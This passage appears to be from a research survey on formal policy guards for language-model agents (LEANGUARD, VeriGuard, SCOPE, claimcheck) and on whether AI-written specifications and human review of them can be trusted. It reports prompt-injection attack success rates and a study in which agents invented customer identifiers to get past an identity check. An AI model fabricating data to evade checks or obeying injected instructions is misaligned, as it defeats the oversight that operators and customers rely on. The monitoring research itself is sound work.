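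The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed data in ways the rules forbid, and guarded agents made none. The guard had little effect on task success, which was 72.7% without it, 68.9% when it only refused a call, and 70.9% when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% is not significant.

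Sankar and colleagues also had a language-model judge read the conversations against the original English policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of those guarded with feedback. By definition, none of the guarded episodes broke the formal rules, so the 6.5% roughly indicates what the rules might miss. The figure is rough because the judge made mistakes, such as flagging 18 roaming activations that were legitimate because the phone line was abroad. Other flags concerned requirements that the formal rules leave out.

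Another group of flags involved customer consent. Many rules require the customer to confirm a change first, and the monitor needs a record of the confirmation. In these tests, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. The theorem still held in those cases, but a learned component had decided whether the customer agreed.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether attackers can hijack the agent with malicious instructions. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent was only allowed to read data, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecoms tasks are a fairer test because they seldom require the agent to change anything. On these tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at 75%. Attacks that cause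 harm through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.

The Cedar pipeline needs the least human work. In a loop that involves no people, Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check them for formal faults, and another model compares them with the English policy. Mondl and colleagues tried it on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had GPT-5.2 draft that policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand.

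Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through the new rules. Depending on the setting, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a medical record. Most of these runs came from ordinary, harmless tasks, and a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all of them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. A live agent could do both after being refused, but a recorded one cannot. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rate as evidence that the new rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. However, they did not measure whether agents could still finish their tasks, so it is unclear whether the rules are thorough or too strict.

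Cedar also decides each request in isolation. To enforce a rule about the order of actions, such as the flown-status rule, the surrounding software would have to keep the history and pass it in with every request.

### Language models that supply the facts

Many policies depend on judgments that no tool returns, such as whether a message is threatening. Even simple facts may appear only in free text. Several systems therefore use a language model at run time to supply these judgments and facts (grounding), and conventional software to reason from them.

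*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) starts from a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses." A language model turns the request into a Python function and a list of conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or chooses the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and uses Nagini, a Python verifier, to prove that the function meets the conditions.

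When the agent acts, another call to a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to that model, the text gives an email address for one recipient and only a name for the other, yet the sample answer lists an address for both. If the model did the same in use, a verified function would check an invented address and might approve an email that goes somewhere else.

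On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard stopped every attack with all four models tested, and so did a plain language-model judge given the same information. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents finished 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the judge. Much of this gap seems to come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. Task success was 38.1% when it blocked the agent's whole action, and 63.3% when it stopped only the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the benchmark cannot show what verification contributes.

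Using a model to extract facts and a solver to apply the rules helps with some policies more than others. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four policies into logic programs. For each question, a smaller model extracted facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver applied the rules. On airline baggage fees, this method answered 61% to 100% of questions correctly, depending on the model, while the same models given the policy as a prompt never exceeded 38%. The method made no consistent difference on workplace conduct, where little reasoning is left for the solver once a model has decided that someone was "under the influence". Both methods scored between 93% and 97% on that policy.

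Income tax was harder. The solver got 31% of cases right with each of the four models, although results on baggage varied widely between models. All four used the same translated program, so the program probably limited accuracy. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, let the facts be uncertain. Their system checks chat replies, not tool calls. For each predicate, such as "the request is harmful", it asks a language model for a true-or-false answer and looks at the probabilities of the two words:

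p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

A logic system called ProbLog multiplies these values, treating them as independent. If "the request is harmful" has probability 0.9 and "the reply is harmful" has 0.7, a rule that requires both gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system refuses or rewrites the reply. But a rule with four conditions, each 80% likely, gets only 0.41 and does not fire. Adding a condition can therefore stop a rule from firing even when the model rates every condition as likely.

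Chatterji and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, with help from GPT-5.5, and tested them on 450 prompts, scoring the replies with a separate model. PL-Guard let through one of the 200 harmful prompts, compared with 12 for a language-model judge and 44 for the unguarded model. It wrongly refused 36 of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 13 for the judge. PL-Guard was therefore stricter than the judge, and a judge with stricter instructions might also have let through fewer harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones. The logic clearly adds a record of which predicates and which rule led to each refusal.

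*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into a Python program that puts narrow questions to a small model. One test policy requires an agent to hand a customer to a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved problem three times. A small model can judge whether two messages concern the same problem, and ordinary code can count how many times the customer has raised it.

SCOPE starts from examples labelled by people and improves the program in rounds. In each round, language models invent cases where the program is likely to depart from the policy, and Claude Opus 4.8 acts as a teacher by labelling them. The system then revises the program. With GPT-5.4 nano answering the narrow questions, the programs were right 78% to 87% of the time on four tasks, compared with 38% to 60% when the same model was given the whole policy at once. The programs were also more consistent.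 On the task where Mazza and Levi repeated each case five times, two open models running the program changed their answer at least once on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 26% and 37% for two large reasoning models judging without it.

The large reasoning models were still more accurate on two of the four tasks. Mazza and Levi note that the program is only as correct as the teacher's interpretation of the policy. The program is in effect a copy of a language-model judge, but it is cheaper, more consistent, and open to inspection.

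| System | Who wrote and corrected the rules | What stays learned at run time |
|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA (He and colleagues) | Language model, then people, a few hours per benchmark | Nothing in the monitor |
| LEANGUARD (Sankar and colleagues) | Language model, then people | Nothing in the rules, but a model recorded consent in tests |
| Cedar pipeline (Mondl and colleagues) | Language models and checking programs | Nothing |
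| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | Language model, with answers from the user if available | Reading the arguments from text |
| Policy-as-Logic (Nair and colleagues) | Language model, with known gaps | Extracting the facts |
| PL-Guard (Chatterji and colleagues) | People, with a language model's help | The probability of each predicate |
| SCOPE (Mazza and Levi) | Language models, from examples that people labelled | Answers to narrow questions |

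A monitor with no language model always gives the same decision for the same input, but it can enforce only what the tools and databases record. Adding a language model lets the rules cover more of the policy, but the logic does not correct any errors the model makes about the facts. If the guarantee takes the model's answers as given, these errors belong in the second term of the two-term bound.

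### Two discouraging figures and their origins

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. Two of the results it reports suggest that the whole approach has serious problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a planning language had the correct meaning. In one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions meant that agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

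The 24.8% comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well GPT-4o translates descriptions of puzzles into PDDL, the standard language for automated planners. In a typical puzzle, a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a puzzle that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. A planner would therefore have produced a valid plan for the wrong problem almost three times out of four. This result is of little use for estimating how well models now translate policies, because GPT-4o is an old model, it had no examples to follow, and the task was to describe a starting position and a goal, not to write rules of conduct.

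The other figure comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes on the airline and shop tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The "verifier" that blocked unsafe actions was the same small model with the policy in its prompt, so the study did not test formal rules. After three failed attempts in a turn, the system accepted the agent's last proposal by default, so a block was not final. The paper describes the 94% as a share of forbidden actions in the abstract but as a share of episodes in the introduction.

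The study found that agents seldom recovered after a block. At best, they completed the task in 21% of episodes with a block, and in the harder shop tasks they almost never did. They often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The extra checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8.

Later results show that blocking need not reduce task success so much. Sankar and colleagues' guard, which uses formal rules and explains its refusals, lowered small models' task success by about two percentage points on average. With a stronger model and a verified plan, He and colleagues' agents completed roughly nine in ten airline and shop tasks without breaking a formal rule. The benchmarks and the definitions of a violation differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the 5% seems to reflect weak agents and a weak verifier more than any general limit on enforcement.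 Dantas and colleagues themselves give the finding their lowest rating for certainty, as they do six of their other eight main claims.

### Specifications that only other models read

Amazon's Bedrock service includes a policy translation product called Automated Reasoning checks. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026), written by two Amazon Web Services employees, describes how it works. A language model turns a policy document into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a common input language for automatic solvers, and stores an English version of each rule beside the formal one. A solver can then test a finished answer against the rules, once the answer has been translated into the same variables.

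Akinfaderin and Subramanian used the product to formalise accounting standards, financial regulations and arithmetic checks, then put the resulting rules into the prompt of an agent that answers questions about company accounts. No solver checked the answers. With the rules, 94.7% of the agent's answers were factually correct, 4.3 percentage points more than without them.

This gain may not depend much on logic. The paper describes giving the agent both the logical and English versions of each rule, but its printed algorithm adds only the "alternate expression", which appears to be the English one. If so, the agent was reading rules that had been translated into logic and back into English, and a clear English summary of the standards might have helped just as much.

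The rules seem to have been useful even though nothing enforced them. But an agent can misread or ignore rules in its prompt, just as it can any other instruction, so a proof about its answers can't rely on them.

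## When a formal specification means what was asked, and how to test it

In several of the systems above, people corrected the translated rules by hand. Researchers have also developed automated tests for translation errors. How many errors these tests can find depends on what counts as an error.

### Four ways to be unfaithful

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, define faithfulness by comparing two sets. Beh(R) is the set of behaviours that the English requirement R allows, and Beh(S) is the set that the formal specification S allows. The specification is faithful if

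**Beh(S) = Beh(R)**

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two sets differ. The requirement is to sort a list, and the specification is that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification is missing the condition that the output must contain the same items as the input.

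The same requirement can illustrate the other failures:

| Failure | Formal specification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output is in increasing order | An empty list is acceptable for every input |
| Too strong | The output has the same items as the input, and each is greater than the one before | No output is acceptable for the input 3, 3 |
| Vacuous | If the input has fewer than zero items, the output is in increasing order | Every output is acceptable |
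| Wrong property | The output has the same items as the input, in decreasing order | For the input 1, 2, 3, only 3, 2, 1 is acceptable |

As with the theorems in the first section, a failed proof usually reveals a specification that is too strong, but a weak or vacuous one goes unnoticed.

No program can test the equation directly, because nobody has written Beh(R) in machine-readable form. Automated tests therefore compare the specification with a substitute for Beh(R), such as a set of examples or a second translation.

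### Checks that need only the formulas

The simplest tests look for specifications that could not be right whatever the requirement was. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a system called VERIMED that runs four such checks on requirements for medical devices. A language model translates each requirement into a formula, usually of the form "if p, then q". A solver then answers four questions, taking into account background facts such as that flow rates are never negative:

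| Check | Question | Meaning of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can all the requirements hold at once? | They contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | Can p ever be true? | The rule never applies |
| Violatability | Can p be true while q is false? | Nothing could break the rule |
| Redundancy | Can p be true and q false while all the other requirements hold? | The other rules already enforce this one |

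Hall and Eiers tried this on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them, and the solver found no problems except two redundant rules. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below a limit. Under another requirement, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If every requirement holds, the alarm can never go off, so an engineer should check whether both requirements are right.

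These checks miss most ordinary mistakes. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and substituted them one at a time. All 64 resulting sets were still consistent. One original rule said to disconnect the patient's filter and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. A set is consistent if all its rules hold together in at least one possible state, and a rule about cold fluid holds trivially whenever the fluid is warm. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty formula with the formula for the original requirement. Someone translating a requirement for the first time has no such formula.

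The weak sorting specification would also pass all four checks, since some programs meet it and others break it. A more demanding check searches for a trivial program that meets the specification. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a system that does this and could well find the program that returns an empty list. It would be less likely to detect a specification that lets a program drop only the duplicates.

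### Running the specification on good and bad outputs

If people have examples of right and wrong outputs, a program can evaluate the specification on each of them. A faithful specification accepts all the right outputs and rejects all the wrong ones. The weak sorting specification would fail this test on a single example, because it accepts an empty list as the output for 3, 1, 2.

Wang and colleagues used this test to study specifications that a language model writes for programs that may have bugs. For 500 programming-contest problems, they collected 500 correct C programs and 903 that gave wrong answers. They gave the model each program and its English requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked it to write a specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against that specification. If the specifications are faithful, Frama-C should reject every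 incorrect program.

Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see why the verifier accepted or rejected a program. They called a specification *weak* if the incorrect program passed verification and the specification accepted most of that program's wrong outputs. They called it *misled* if the incorrect program passed for another reason, typically because the model had described what the program did instead of what it was required to do.

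Wang and colleagues judged that each of the three models they tested wrote a correct specification for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 did best, with 26.0%. The verifier accepted an incorrect program in 185 of 2,709 attempts, and in 111 of those the specification was misled. The models ran with reasoning mode switched off, so they might do better with it on.

The figure of one quarter is rough. It could be too high, because the classification does not check whether a "correct" specification also rejects right outputs, so one that rejected everything would count as correct. It could also be too low, because the test could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many complicated, and some of these may have been faithful. When people examined 150 specifications by hand, they judged 41 correct, while the automated test classified 29 as correct.

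A successful proof can be weak evidence that a specification matches the requirement. For correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification 36.6% of the time when the model was given only the code, and 25.2% when it was also given the requirement. In one problem, the program must compute the number of cells in a diamond shape that is defined step by step. Given the requirement as well as the code, the model wrote a step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, matched it. Given only the code, the model copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. The formula was right, but a wrong one would have passed the same way.

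Wang and colleagues also compared their method with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in English about whether a program meets its requirement. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect programs. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt scored 91% and the basic specification method scored 26%, but the 26% counts an incorrect program as accepted unless its specification was classed as correct. Based on the verifier's verdicts alone, the method would have scored about 61%. This is still much lower than HoarePrompt's score, mainly because the method produced no proof for most correct programs.

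Running a specification can also reveal errors that are invisible in English. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives an example about inserting an item into a Java list. One candidate specification read well in English and got a perfect score from a language-model judge, but evaluating it crashed if the inserted item was null, Java's marker for "no object". The judge gave another candidate a low score because it covered only positions below the list's length, which left out insertion at the end. The paper's tool, Monty, combines running the specifications with the judge's scores. With a small open model, the share of returned specifications that were correct rose by about 17 percentage points on one dataset, to 91.6%, and by 21 points on a second, to 85%.

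The main limitation of running examples is that they cover only the cases someone thought to include. They also require people to know which outputs are right. This is easy for sorting but much harder for "harmful advice".

### Comparing two independent translations

When researchers have no examples, they can translate the same requirement twice and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, at least one is wrong or the requirement is ambiguous.

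VERIMED finds ambiguity by asking the model for five separate translations of each requirement and comparing every pair. The solver looks for a state that satisfies one formula in the pair but not the other, checking both directions. If it finds none, the formulas are equivalent. Any state it finds is a concrete example of the disagreement.

Of the 64 hemodialysis requirements, 12 produced translations that disagreed. Two of these limit how much air a sensor may detect in the blood before the machine reacts. The limit is 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min", so the text gives two limits for a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The solver found this value, and the model rewrote the requirements so that the 0.2 mL limit applies at 200 mL/min.

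After such rewrites, all five translations agreed for every requirement, but the rewriting also changed what some requirements meant. One requirement said that a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume", and the rewritten version mentions only the rate. The translations then agreed because the rewrite had dropped the volume option. VERIMED shows each rewritten requirement to the user, who would have to notice the missing words.

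Agreement can be rare even for simple conditions. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, had language models formalise the numerical entry conditions of clinical trials, such as a minimum age. One copy of a model wrote a specification in Dafny. Another wrote a program from the same English text without seeing the specification, and Dafny checked whether the two always gave the same answer. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they agreed on 59.3% of 91 documents, but on only 2 of the 13 documents with eight or more conditions (15.4%). Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions, because Maji told one copy to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended. A newer pair of models agreed on 34.4% of documents.

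Some of the agreements that Maji recorded with other pairs of models were also worthless. In one, the model writing the program found no conditions in the text, so its program called the other model's specification and returned the result. Dafny accepted this because it was comparing the specification with itself. In another, the agreed specification contradicted itself, so no patient could join the trial.

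Translators, like judges, can also share mistakes, especially when they are copies of one model, as in VERIMED.

### Translating back into English

A third approach is to translate the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses this as one step in a longer loop. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a model tries to identify which step went wrong and repair it.

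Amrollahi and colleagues tested the loop on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Before repairs, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model and the type of law. With repairs, the best combination of models reached 91% for traffic and 95% for wildlife.

However, the solver does not check the formulas against the original rule. Suppose the first step turns "sort the list" into "the output is in increasing order". An accurate translator will turn this formula into an English sentence about order and then back into the same formula. The test passes even though the formula omits the requirement to keep the same items. Whenever the second and third steps are accurate, the test passes regardless of any mistakes in the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the loop misses conditions dropped at the start.

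The test is still somewhat informative, probably because rules that are hard to translate cause problems at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the solver's test and 29% of those that failed. The rate of apparent errors was therefore roughly half as high among rules that passed, though the model is a fairly unreliable judge. All 64 of VERIMED's hemodialysis formulas passed the same kind of test, so their passing is only weak evidence that they were faithful.

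Catching errors in the first step requires comparing the back-translation with the original requirement. *Clover* (2023) includes an early version of this test, along with checks that a program matches its description and its specification. Amster and colleagues developed the idea further in claimcheck.

### claimcheck

To check whether a specification matches its requirement, claimcheck splits the task between two language models. One translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and the other judges whether that translation and the requirement guarantee the same thing. Amster and colleagues argue that showing a single model both the requirement and the specification biases it, because after reading "sort a list" it is more likely to interpret the specification as describing sorting.

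One requirement in the tests was to remove the front element of an array. The specification instead required the result to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which the first model correctly described as all elements except the last. The judge rejected the specification because this description did not match "front".

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and the rest are in the proof languages Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The Dafny specifications describe small textbook programs, and the others state university competition problems. Each unfaithful pair is a faithful pair with one side altered, for example by changing a number or negating a theorem.

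A judge could do well on such a benchmark by spotting signs of editing, without understanding the specification. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 *controls*, in which they rewrote a specification without changing its meaning, for example by adding a double negation. They used machine proofs to establish that the meaning was unchanged in Dafny and Lean, and a general argument about each type of rewrite in Isabelle and Rocq. The controls make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs.

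All 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs pass verification. In 62 of them, the creators altered the English requirement, so the specification itself is sound. In the other 120, the specification is wrong, and verification does not detect the error.

The main measure is *macro recall*, the average of two rates: the share of faithful pairs that the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects. A judge that always gave the same answer would score 50%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 translating and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, the results were:

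| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Single call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, with the judge also seeing the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

claimcheck's judge also has the list, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the gain is 4 to 6 points. Keeping the requirement from the first model does seem to matter. When Amster and colleagues let it see the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6 to 9 points.

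Macro recall gives equal weight to false alarms and missed errors, but for safety a missed error is usually worse. Most of claimcheck's gain comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the single call with the list caught 95.9% of unfaithful statements, and claimcheck caught only 88.4%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 Lean specifications are unfaithful. This is a plausible rate, since Bursuc and colleagues' audit of the vericoding benchmark found about a tenth of its specifications too weak. The two methods would then perform as follows:

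| | Specifications flagged for review | Unfaithful ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with the list | 361 | 4 |
| claimcheck | 202 | 12 |

A company with enough reviewers might reasonably prefer the single call. In Dafny, however, claimcheck both caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms.

The choice of judge can matter more than the method. With a plain single call, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4% to 94.8%, which beats claimcheck with Sonnet in every language but Dafny. Amster and colleagues tried several judges with the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification. This version scored 19 to 25 points higher than a plain single call with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker judge, but only 0.6 to 3.9 points higher with Gemini, where it came within a point of a single call with the list. Separating the two steps may therefore become unnecessary as models improve.

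The errors in the benchmark may also be easier to find than real ones. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than 80% of the unfaithful statements are just the right statement negated. Mathesis, an earlier comparison, used Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled. Back-translation did worse than a direct judge in that comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. Mathesis used an older model, but its result suggests that claimcheck's advantage might not carry over to the mistakes that models actually make. Claimcheck's specifications are also all short enough to read at a glance, unlike the thousands of lines behind some theorems.

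### When a specification only needs to err on one side

A specification does not always have to match the requirement exactly. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, distinguish two uses. A company enforcing a specification needs one that is *sufficient*, meaning that it allows only what the requirement allows. Such a specification can safely be too strong, though it may then reject acceptable systems. A customer relying on a specification that someone else has promised to meet needs one that is *necessary*, meaning that it claims no more than the requirement guarantees, so it can safely be too weak.

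Their method starts with several candidate formulas from a language model. A solver works out which candidates imply which others and arranges them in an *entailment graph*, from the strongest to the weakest. To find a sufficient formula, the search starts with the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones only if this is safe. Suppose that it is at formula u and considering a weaker formula v. The cases that v allows and u does not are

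v ∧ ¬u

A language model reads the requirement and decides whether all these extra cases are acceptable. If so, the search moves to v; otherwise it stays at u.

One of their examples is an Amazon Web Services rule that all "methods" in a "stage" must have logging enabled. A stage is a deployed version of a programming interface, and its methods are the kinds of request that it handles. The model produced ten candidates with four different meanings. Two of these were:

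- M ∧ L: the stage has at least one method, and every method has logging enabled.
- M → L: if the stage has any methods, every one of them has logging enabled.

The weaker formula, M → L, differs from M ∧ L only in also allowing stages with no methods. The language model did not accept these stages, so the search stayed with M ∧ L. This was right, because Amazon treats a stage with no logging configured as a violation. A majority vote would have chosen M → L by four candidates to three, and a stage with no methods would have met the rule vacuously.

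Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that the selected formula is sufficient if the language model never accepts an unacceptable extra case. If the model wrongly rejects a case, the formula is only stricter than necessary. The theorem assumes that the model reads the requirement as its author intended. They write that "no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence."

They tested the method on 64 Amazon rules. For 44 of these, all the candidates were equivalent, so there was nothing to choose between. An expert judged the selections for the other 20:

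| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same language model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row suggests that the graph helps, since the same model did much worse when it judged each whole formula against the requirement. Judging a small difference between two formulas is apparently easier. But with only 20 cases, the true rate of unsafe selections could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The test also leaves out the 44 unanimous cases, where all the candidates could have shared an error.

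A larger test on 152 rules did find errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which had also generated the candidates and made the decisions, flagged 13 selections as suspicious, and people confirmed a problem in each. In three, the model had wrongly accepted extra cases. In the other ten, none of the candidates was sufficient, so the search could not have found a safe formula. Acar and Goldweber count these ten as cases where the method declined to answer, which gives a success rate of 98%. But their program does not check whether its starting formulas are sufficient, and people noticed the problem afterwards. Without this human review, at least 13 of the 152 selections (8.6%) would have been unsafe.

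### Dangers that the requirement never mentions

All of these tests compare the specification with the English requirement, directly or indirectly. Their place in the two-term bound becomes clear if the second term, harm although the specification is met, is split in two:

**P(harm although specification met) ≤ P(requirement violated although specification met) + P(harm although requirement met)**

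The derivation is the same as for the original bound. A faithful or sufficient specification reduces the first term on the right to zero but does not change the other term, which depends only on what people wrote in English.

Some written requirements also never become formulas. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, drew up 71 requirements for robots that work with people. The formal model could express only 52 of them, because it cannot represent some things, such as physical damage. Their system filters out the rest. Testing the 52 translations would not reveal that the other 19 were missing, so someone would have to compare the finished specification with the whole list.

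A danger that nobody wrote down is even harder to find. The owner of the water tank in the first section asked only that the level never exceed 100 litres. The formula for this is consistent, rejects every overflow and translates back into the same English sentence, and any two competent translators would agree on it. But the formula also allows the tank to run dry, which would burn out the boiler. A set of bad examples would expose the omission only if somebody had already thought of the danger and included a dry tank.

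## Whether people can check a specification that an AI wrote

People can read an AI-written formula and correct it before anyone relies on it, which they cannot do with a neural network. Many of the systems described so far depend on this human check. SOTERIA's team corrected its policy formulas by hand, and nl2spec leaves the final decision to its user. But the check helps only if people notice when a formula is wrong, and experiments suggest that they often don't.

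### Capture the flag

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants saw a map and an STL specification that restricted blue's movements, and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, at least one plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. Each person judged 30 specifications.

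The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who answered "guaranteed" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, this habit would lead people to approve specifications that permit harm.

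Participants who reported more familiarity with formal methods scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.28. The 13 participants who knew the field best were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether working through examples would help. They gave 55 people a similar game with longer specifications and only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw routes before answering. They had to draw three winning routes that met the specification to call it safe, or one losing route that met it to call it unsafe. The group that drew no routes scored 62%, the group that drew routes scored 66%, and the group that also had software check that their routes met the specification scored 67%. These differences are not statistically significant, but with only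 about 15 people per group, the analysis could easily have missed a ten-point improvement.

### Reading formulas and writing them

In capture the flag, people have to understand a formula and also work out its consequences on a map. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding alone. It asked students and researchers who had used or studied LTL to describe short formulas in English and to write formulas for English sentences. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more students and the attendees of a research symposium, mostly with questions about a variant of LTL for runs that end. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

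| Group | Judging whether a run satisfies a formula | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2022 study | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2022 study | – | 15% | 28% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2024 study | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 40 students on a course about the variant, 2024 study | 2–3% | 16% | 21–25% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, 2024 study | 20% | 39% | 63% |

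Every group made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which is encouraging for AI-written specifications because the person only has to read them. But even the researchers misdescribed about one short formula in seven. Half of the 57 logic students misread strong until as weak until at least once. These students might have missed that the strong stairwell formula requires an all-clear to come eventually.

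It is unclear how much training helps. The students on the specialised course did better than the symposium's experts, but the students had just had lectures on the subject and answered as homework, while the experts initially had 15 minutes. Siu and colleagues describe older research on another specification language, Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

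### A run that exposes a wrong formula

People made the fewest mistakes when they judged a single run. Several tools take advantage of this by showing the user a *distinguishing run*, a short example that one candidate formula allows and another forbids.

Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. The same requirement for a hospital pump would be "The pump gives exactly one dose." One expert's answer, rewritten for the pump, was

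**F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose)**

In words, at some step the pump gives a dose, and from the next step on it never gives another. This sounds right, but it is wrong. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made the same kind of mistake. A correct formula is

**¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose)**

This one also requires that the pump give no dose before the one that the formula describes. The following run distinguishes the two formulas:

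| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gives a dose | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The first formula allows this run, because the pump gives a dose at step 3 and never again. It would also allow 50 doses, as long as the pump then stopped giving them. The second formula forbids the run, because another dose follows the one at step 1. A nurse who couldn't read either formula would still see immediately that the patient got two doses.

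An English paraphrase might not have exposed the error. "At some point the pump gives a dose, and after that it gives no more" accurately describes the wrong formula, but most people would take it to mean a single dose. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reanalysed data on LTL mistakes and linked them to meanings like this one, which a sentence implies but doesn't state.

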